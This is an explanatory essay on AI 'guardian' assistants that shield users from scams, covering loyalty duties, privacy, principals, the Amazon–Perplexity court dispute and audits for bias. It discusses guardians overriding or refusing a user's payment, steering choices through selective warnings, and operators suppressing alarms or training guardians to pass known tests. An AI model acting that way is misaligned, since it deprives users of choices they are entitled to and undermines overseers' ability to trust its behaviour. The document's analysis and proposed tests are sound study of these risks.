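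Courts and lawmakers have also made vague duties more precise. Many US states require trustees to invest according to modern portfolio theory, a standard method of balancing risk and return. Benthall and Shekman imagine a similar "prudent user rule", under which a social media company couldn't defend an addictive service by pointing out how much people used it. But such standards ignore unusual wishes. A trustee doesn't necessarily have to drop companies whose politics a client dislikes. A guardian that followed such a standard might treat Ellen's investment in her brother's café as a mistake.

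A user's wishes can also conflict. Ellen wants to protect her savings and to make the payment that would lose them. Lawyers disagree about whether a loyal agent should follow instructions or use its own judgement about the person's interests. Benthall and Shekman prefer the second approach, because people can't understand complex systems well enough to instruct them. Their example is an email company that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. A guardian that holds a payment for an hour does something similar, but the example doesn't justify refusing the payment altogether, which goes much further.

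The Consumer Reports standard for AI financial products includes both a duty of loyalty to the consumer's financial interests and a right to override the AI system's actions. The two are usually compatible, but they conflict in a "safe account" scam.

The last objection is that a loyal agent will probably cost more, because its maker gives up commissions and takes on legal risk. Aguirre and colleagues worry that loyal assistants might go mainly to people who can afford them. Greenwood replies that companies selling software to law firms already accept limited duties to act for the firm and keep its secrets, because lawyers often couldn't use the software otherwise. But law firms can insist on such terms. Aguirre and colleagues concede that consumers have often preferred speed and a low price to privacy and transparency, so market pressure probably won't be enough.

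A company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who may want the commissions. Benthall and Shekman answer that if the law penalised disloyalty to users, shareholders would also benefit from avoiding the penalties.

### A cautious guardian can steer people too

A guardian can push people towards worse choices even when its operator is honest. In the warden experiment, some users with an honest broker became more concerned about the worst case than about the best expected return. A note can have this effect even if everything in it is true. Suppose one fund gains £600 on average but could lose £1,000, while another gains £200 on average and could lose £100. A guardian that mentions only the possible losses will push people towards the second fund, which earns £400 less on average. The second fund might suit Ellen if she couldn't afford to lose £1,000, but the guardian would have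 to ask her whether she could.

People may readily follow a guardian's advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. A guardian would give advice for years to people who installed it for protection. The researchers also cite evidence that a monitor's mistakes can turn people away from accurate information.

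A dishonest operator could favor a company without making any false statements, by slightly raising the threshold for alarms about that company's offers. Users would have no way to notice the missing alarms. Warnings based on facts that users can check, such as the name on an account, limit the damage from false alarms but don't help when the operator deliberately suppresses a warning.

### A guardian that reads everything

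A guardian that reads all of Ellen's messages and listens to all her calls will hold a detailed record of her life and of what her friends tell her in confidence. That record would also be useful to an advertiser or a blackmailer.

Processing data on the user's own device is the most direct way to protect their privacy. Muse instead keeps each person's data on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta said in September that a later version, due before the end of 2026, would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta couldn't read it. A warden with four billion parameters did well in simulations, so a small model on a phone may be enough for part of the work. But local processing protects only privacy. The operator still writes the software and could use the next update to make the guardian favour a partner, without seeing any conversations.

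Privacy also makes a guardian harder to hold to account. If it stayed silent while a sales agent misled Ellen, an investigator would need to know what it had read. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs needed to trace a system's mistakes can themselves become surveillance. They suggest layered records, limits on who can see each layer, and different retention rules for routine data and evidence. Ellen's phone could keep the full log under her control for a few months and send the operator only the number of alarms about each company.

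Suppose Ellen's son installs the guardian on her phone and pays for it. He may be the best person to contact in an emergency, but he might also want to protect his inheritance. If she started giving money to an honest new partner, her son might welcome a guardian that treated every gift as a romance scam. The thief in elder exploitation cases is often a relative, so an operator can't assume that whoever installed the guardian has good intentions.

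Benthall and Shekman distinguish between principals and operators. They describe a medical AI system that must serve its patients' best interests, while the staff who run it use a separate interface that mostly follows their instructions. In the same way, Ellen's son could help with the settings while she remained the principal. He might receive an alert to call her, but not a transcript of her conversations. She should be able to see every alert he gets and to remove him, but the removal should take effect after a short delay so that a scammer couldn't have her do it during a call.

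### Whether a platform can shut the guardian out

A guardian can't protect Ellen in a shop that blocks it. American courts are now deciding a closely related dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

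In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that kept the assistant out of its customers' accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. The main US law on hacking applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. The court also wrote that keeping the order would "impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

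The ruling concerns only access under the federal law and a similar Californian one. A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, as McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains. Amazon soon relied on those terms to block Muse, starting on 20 September, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The court had ruled on the facts then before it, so new evidence could change the outcome.

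Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta says passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Amazon's point about identification is reasonable, because if Ellen's guardian expects sales agents to declare whom they work for, it's hard to argue that her own agent should hide. But a shop that can recognise her agent can also refuse it or show it different offers.

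Where the software runs may matter legally as well as for privacy. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the appeals court relied on the fact that the user's own browser sent the requests to Amazon. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so a court could more easily decide that Meta, rather than the user, is accessing Amazon. A guardian on Ellen's phone that only read pages she had opened would have a stronger case than either browser. Amazon could still forbid such a guardian in its terms and perhaps close her account.

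Commenting on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman writes that websites need to be able to keep out hostile software, but that they will claim more control than they need, and users could break contracts without realising it. One compromise would be a law that let a guardian read whatever its user can see, but left shops free to turn away agents that make purchases. Shops would probably also want a ban on using guardians to copy their prices in bulk.

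### Tests for divided loyalty

Outsiders could test whether a guardian favours its maker by writing a few hundred manipulative sales messages and showing it two versions of each, identical except that one names the maker's product and the other a rival's. A guardian loyal to its user should flag both versions equally often. If it flagged 80% of the rivals' messages and 70% of its maker's, comparing about 290 messages of each kind would give a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Outsiders would need to run the same test with honest messages, because a guardian can also favour its maker by raising false alarms about rivals.

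Testers could compare a bank's guardian's warnings about moving savings to another bank with its warnings about moving the same sum into the bank's own investment fund. They could test a shopping agent by offering it the same item at $425 and $450 and varying which seller has a deal with the agent's maker. The agent should choose the cheaper offer either way. Since outsiders rarely know who has a deal, the maker would have to disclose its partners to the testers or let them set up a fictitious one.

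Researchers could test Meta's promise about advertising separately. They could open many matched accounts, tell Muse on half of them about a plan to take up beekeeping, and count the beekeeping ads Instagram shows each account. They would have to keep Muse off the websites of beekeeping shops, because those sites can report their visitors to advertisers.

A company that knew the test messages could train its guardian to flag them, so testers would need new messages for each test and accounts that look like ordinary customers'. They would also have to repeat the tests after major updates.
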